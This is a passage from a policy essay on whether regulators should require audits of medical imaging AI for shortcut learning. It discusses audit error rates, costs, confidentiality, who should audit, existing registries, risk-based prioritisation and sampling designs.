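Audits also make mistakes, and compulsion would give those mistakes legal consequences. Suppose a regulator orders audits of 1,000 products, of which 200 have a harmful shortcut. The audit detects 70% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the others. (Both rates are invented, because nobody has measured them for a complete audit.)

| Products | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
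| 200 with a harmful shortcut | 140 | 60 |
| 800 without one | 80 | 720 |

More than a third of the 220 flagged products would have nothing wrong with them, and 60 faulty products would have passed an official audit.

Testing many subgroups makes false alarms more likely. If an auditor runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. A law could therefore require a second test after an alarm, such as rerunning the system on images with the drain erased, before requiring anyone to restrict or withdraw the product.

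False reassurance is harder to prevent. A hospital may monitor a product less carefully once it has passed an audit, even if the audit tested only six cues. A certificate should therefore list the cues tested and should not declare the product free of shortcuts. Normal-looking heat maps would be particularly poor grounds for a certificate.

### Who would bear the cost

No one seems to have published how many staff hours a full shortcut audit takes. The pneumothorax audit needed 392 X-rays with reliable diagnoses. If a radiologist took three minutes to check each one, the checking would take about 20 hours, before any editing or analysis.

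*Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites a study of 2,425 American hospitals that used predictive models, in which only 61% tested accuracy on their own data and 44% tested for bias. Rural hospitals and those serving deprived areas tested less often than well-resourced ones. The American Hospital Association says that many hospitals without the staff for such work haven't deployed AI tools, so a duty to audit could discourage them further.

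Putting the duty on developers would help, but hospitals would probably still pay part of the cost. The association itself notes that developers often pass application fees on through higher prices. Small firms would also suffer more than large ones. A $200,000 audit would cost a company $200 per customer if it supplies 1,000 hospitals, but $20,000 if it supplies ten.

Patients can lose a useful tool because of its cost. AuntMinnieEurope's *ECR*, a report from a European radiology congress in 2026, describes a chest X-ray program at a district hospital in London. While the hospital used it, the share of CT scans done within the national target time rose from around 20% to nearly 50%. The hospital stopped using the program in 2025 because the funding ran out. Some trainees then found they could no longer report X-rays confidently. Other changes may have contributed to the faster scans, but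 the case shows that a regulator should count the harm from losing a useful tool as well as from keeping a faulty one.

These are good arguments against auditing every product at every hospital, but weaker ones against auditing each product once centrally and asking each hospital only for a short local test.

### Trade secrets and patient records

Competitors could copy a model's weights and training data, so developers have reason to protect them. Liu and colleagues therefore accept that outsiders will rarely see a model's code and parameters, and recommend testing the model through its outputs instead.

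A shortcut audit needs slightly more than the system's outputs, because they don't show whether a cue predicted the diagnosis in training. A table of counts from the training data would usually be enough. For example, it might show that drains appeared on 60% of X-rays with a collapsed lung and 5% of the others, which reveals no weights and identifies no patient. The developer should merge any groups so small that someone might recognise a person in them. If the counts raised a serious concern, a regulator could inspect the data on the developer's premises.

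Hospitals need confidentiality too, because they have to keep their test images from the developer. One solution is to run the software on the hospital's own systems and send out only the results for each group, which also keeps patients' records in the hospital.

Confidentiality is therefore a good reason to limit what an auditor takes away, but a poor reason to refuse an audit altogether.

### Who should carry it out

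| Reviewer | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Has the training data and the model | Gains if the product passes, and doesn't see local routines |
| Operator | Knows local routines and can follow up patients | Often lacks staff and access |
| Independent auditor | Can compare several products | Depends on others for access, and may depend on the developer for its fee |
| Regulator | Can demand access | Can't know every hospital's routines |
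| Developer and operator together | Combine the data with local knowledge | Neither is independent, and each may leave the work to the other |

The American Hospital Association and the American College of Surgeons want vendors to do the monitoring. That is reasonable for checking the training data, but a vendor can't know that one hospital has started taking X-rays before inserting a drain instead of afterwards.

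Hospitals can also be developers. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 55% of American hospitals with predictive AI used at least some tools they had developed themselves. Many of these tools were probably modified commercial products. If a hospital changes a product, the original developer's audit may no longer apply to it.

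Liu and colleagues propose that developers and operators audit jointly, but they leave open who should conduct the audit. Auditing requires both computing and clinical skills, which medical schools don't teach together. Liu and colleagues note that the radiologists' college for Australia and New Zealand has recommended that each imaging department appoint a radiologist with the skills to audit its AI regularly. Suitably trained clinicians are rare in both Britain and Australia.

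Joint audits seem the best of these options for routine work, because neither side alone has all the information. They would be more credible if a regulator occasionally repeated one with its own test cases.

### Arrangements that already exist

Assess-AI, a registry run by the American College of Radiology, is probably the largest working scheme with published prices. A hospital sends in its AI programs' results, the matching radiology reports with patients' identities removed, and details of each scan. A language model extracts the diagnosis from each report, and the registry calculates how often the program agreed with that diagnosis. Each hospital can then compare its figures with national figures and those of similar hospitals.

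The American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI FAQs* lists fees from $1,500 for the smallest practices to $12,500 for the largest, plus a one-time registration fee of $500. Basic monitoring therefore seems affordable for many hospitals, although these fees don't include their own staff's time.

The registry covers a dozen tasks, including the detection of collapsed lungs. It records the imaging equipment and software version, so it could reveal that a program agrees less often with radiologists on one make of scanner. But if a program and a radiologist miss the same collapsed lung, the registry counts their agreement as a success. A radiologist who has seen the program's answer may also be more likely to repeat it. And unless someone records which patients have chest drains, the registry can't be used to compare patients with and without them.

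The college does not seem to have published how many hospitals participate. AHRA, an association of imaging managers, points out that thousands of facilities already contribute to the college's older registries, but that shows only how many could join the new one.

The college also runs a recognition programme, ARCH-AI, which requires membership of the registry. Recognised centres must have local experts test each model on local data. According to the American College of Radiology, in 2026 it approved a wider set of recommendations, under which hospitals would keep an inventory of their AI tools, test them before use and decide in advance when to stop using them. An AI committee of clinical, technical and compliance leaders would oversee this. All of this is voluntary. The committee could easily include a shortcut audit by adding suspected cues to the inventory and the tests.

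How well such committees work depends heavily on money. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* cites interviews at academic medical centres that found three kinds of arrangement, "well-defined", "emerging" and "interpersonal", shaped by each centre's resources. Small hospitals probably have less to spend than these centres.

Assurance laboratories could do some of the work for hospitals by testing products on behalf of many at once, which would spread the cost and give small hospitals access to experts. Michael Pencina and Nigam Shah, two of the researchers behind *All models are local*, were among those who proposed a national network of such laboratories in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. But a laboratory would not test products on the hospital's own patients, so the criticism that Youssef and colleagues make of external tests would apply here too.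 Laboratories would be most useful for tests that need special skills, such as editing drains out of X-rays, followed by a short test at each hospital.

### Which systems to review first

Almost everyone in this debate wants the amount of scrutiny to depend on the risk. A regulator could rank systems by estimating how many extra errors a shortcut would cause and how many would reach patients.

Suppose program A reads 200,000 X-rays a year and program B reads 20,000, and a shortcut would add five errors per 1,000 in each. Program A would make 1,000 extra errors, but only 100 would reach patients if a radiologist reads every image and catches 90% of the errors. Program B would make 100, and all of them would reach patients if nobody checks its work. The two programs deserve equal priority for review if the errors are equally harmful. If A's errors delay treatment by an hour and B's lead to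 missed cancers, B should be reviewed first.

The regulator shouldn't assume that human checks work as well in practice as in theory. At the London hospital, radiologists came to depend on the program. If the radiologist reading program A's images caught only half the errors, 500 would reach patients instead of 100.

The age of the training data matters because equipment and routines change. Epic reported the performance of its first sepsis model using data from 2013 to 2015, according to Youssef and colleagues, and many organisations still had that version in 2025. The high stakes, the number of patients and the old data would put it near the top of any ranking by risk. Yet the American Hospital Association wants the FDA to exempt tools that support clinical decisions, which could include sepsis alarms, depending on how the agency defines the exemption. Ranking tools by risk would work better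 than exempting them by product type.

### What should trigger a new review

An audit covers one version of a product, used with particular equipment and routines. When the version, equipment or routines change, someone should repeat the tests that the change could affect.

| Change | Who usually knows first | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New scanner, or new software on an old one | Operator | A local test on new images, and a check of the alarm threshold |
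| New site | Both | A trial in silent mode, with results for each important cue |
| Model update | Developer | The saved pairs of edited and unedited images, then a local test |
| New clinical practice, such as an earlier chest drain | Clinical staff | A separate score for patients with and without the cue |

The evaluation of Google's mammography software shows why use at a new site should trigger a review. After testing the software on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services, the researchers ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect anyone's care. The new data differed enough that they had to reset the alarm threshold. They don't attribute this to a shortcut, but a hospital doesn't need to know the cause before it retests.

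Developers and operators learn of different changes, so a duty on developers alone would miss several changes that should prompt a review. A developer may never hear that a hospital's scanner has new software, for example. A law could require operators to report such changes and developers to say which ones call for a new test. It should also set a maximum interval between reviews, since some changes, such as a sensor wearing out, happen without anyone deciding to make them.

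### A census or a sample

A regulator could audit every system in use, or it could audit a random sample to find out how common shortcuts are. Auditing every system would be expensive. The American Hospital Association counts over 1,240 AI devices that the FDA has approved, and a shortcut may do harm at one hospital but not at another. In the survey that Richwine and colleagues analysed, 1,298 hospitals used AI to help read medical images, so auditing just one program at each would take that many audits, and many American hospitals did not answer the survey.

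Auditing a random sample would cost much less than auditing all 1,240 devices. If the audits made no mistakes, a sample of about 90 would be enough to estimate the share that rely on a shortcut to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence. That would be precise enough to test, at least for American medical devices, Müller's conjecture that as many as half of all systems rely on shortcuts.

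Audits do make mistakes, but a regulator can correct a sample's total for them if it knows the error rates:

true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

With the invented rates used earlier, the sample would need about 220 devices to keep the same precision. If the audit flagged 48 of them, or 22%, the corrected share would be (0.22 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10), or 20%. A regulator could estimate the error rates by including some models with known shortcuts, and some clean ones, among those it sends to the auditors, without telling them which they are. The correction applies only to the total and can't identify which of the 48 flagged products were flagged wrongly. The audit's errors are therefore a weaker objection to a sample than to a census that decides what happens to each product.

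Even if a regulator reviewed only a sample of products, it would need some power to compel developers to take part. Suppose it selects 100 products and the developers of 30 refuse. If 14 of the other 70 fail, the failure rate among those reviewed is 20%. But the rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 14%, if none of the 30 missing products would fail, to 44%, if all of them would. Developers who suspect a fault have the most reason to refuse. A law that required only the developers of selected products to take part would affect far fewer companies than a general duty to audit.

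The regulator would also have to decide whether to count products or patients. A random sample of products gives a rarely used program the same weight as Epic's widely used sepsis model. To estimate how many patients are exposed to shortcuts, the regulator should make a product's chance of selection proportional to the number of patients it assesses. That requires a record of where each product is used, which a list of approved devices doesn't provide.

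Auditing only a sample of products does not protect patients whose hospital uses a faulty product that was not sampled. A regulator could therefore audit every product above a certain level of risk and a random sample of the rest. The regulator could also use the sample to judge whether auditing every product was worth the cost. If 2% of the 1,240 devices had a harmful shortcut, there would be about 25 to find, but at 40% there would be about 500.
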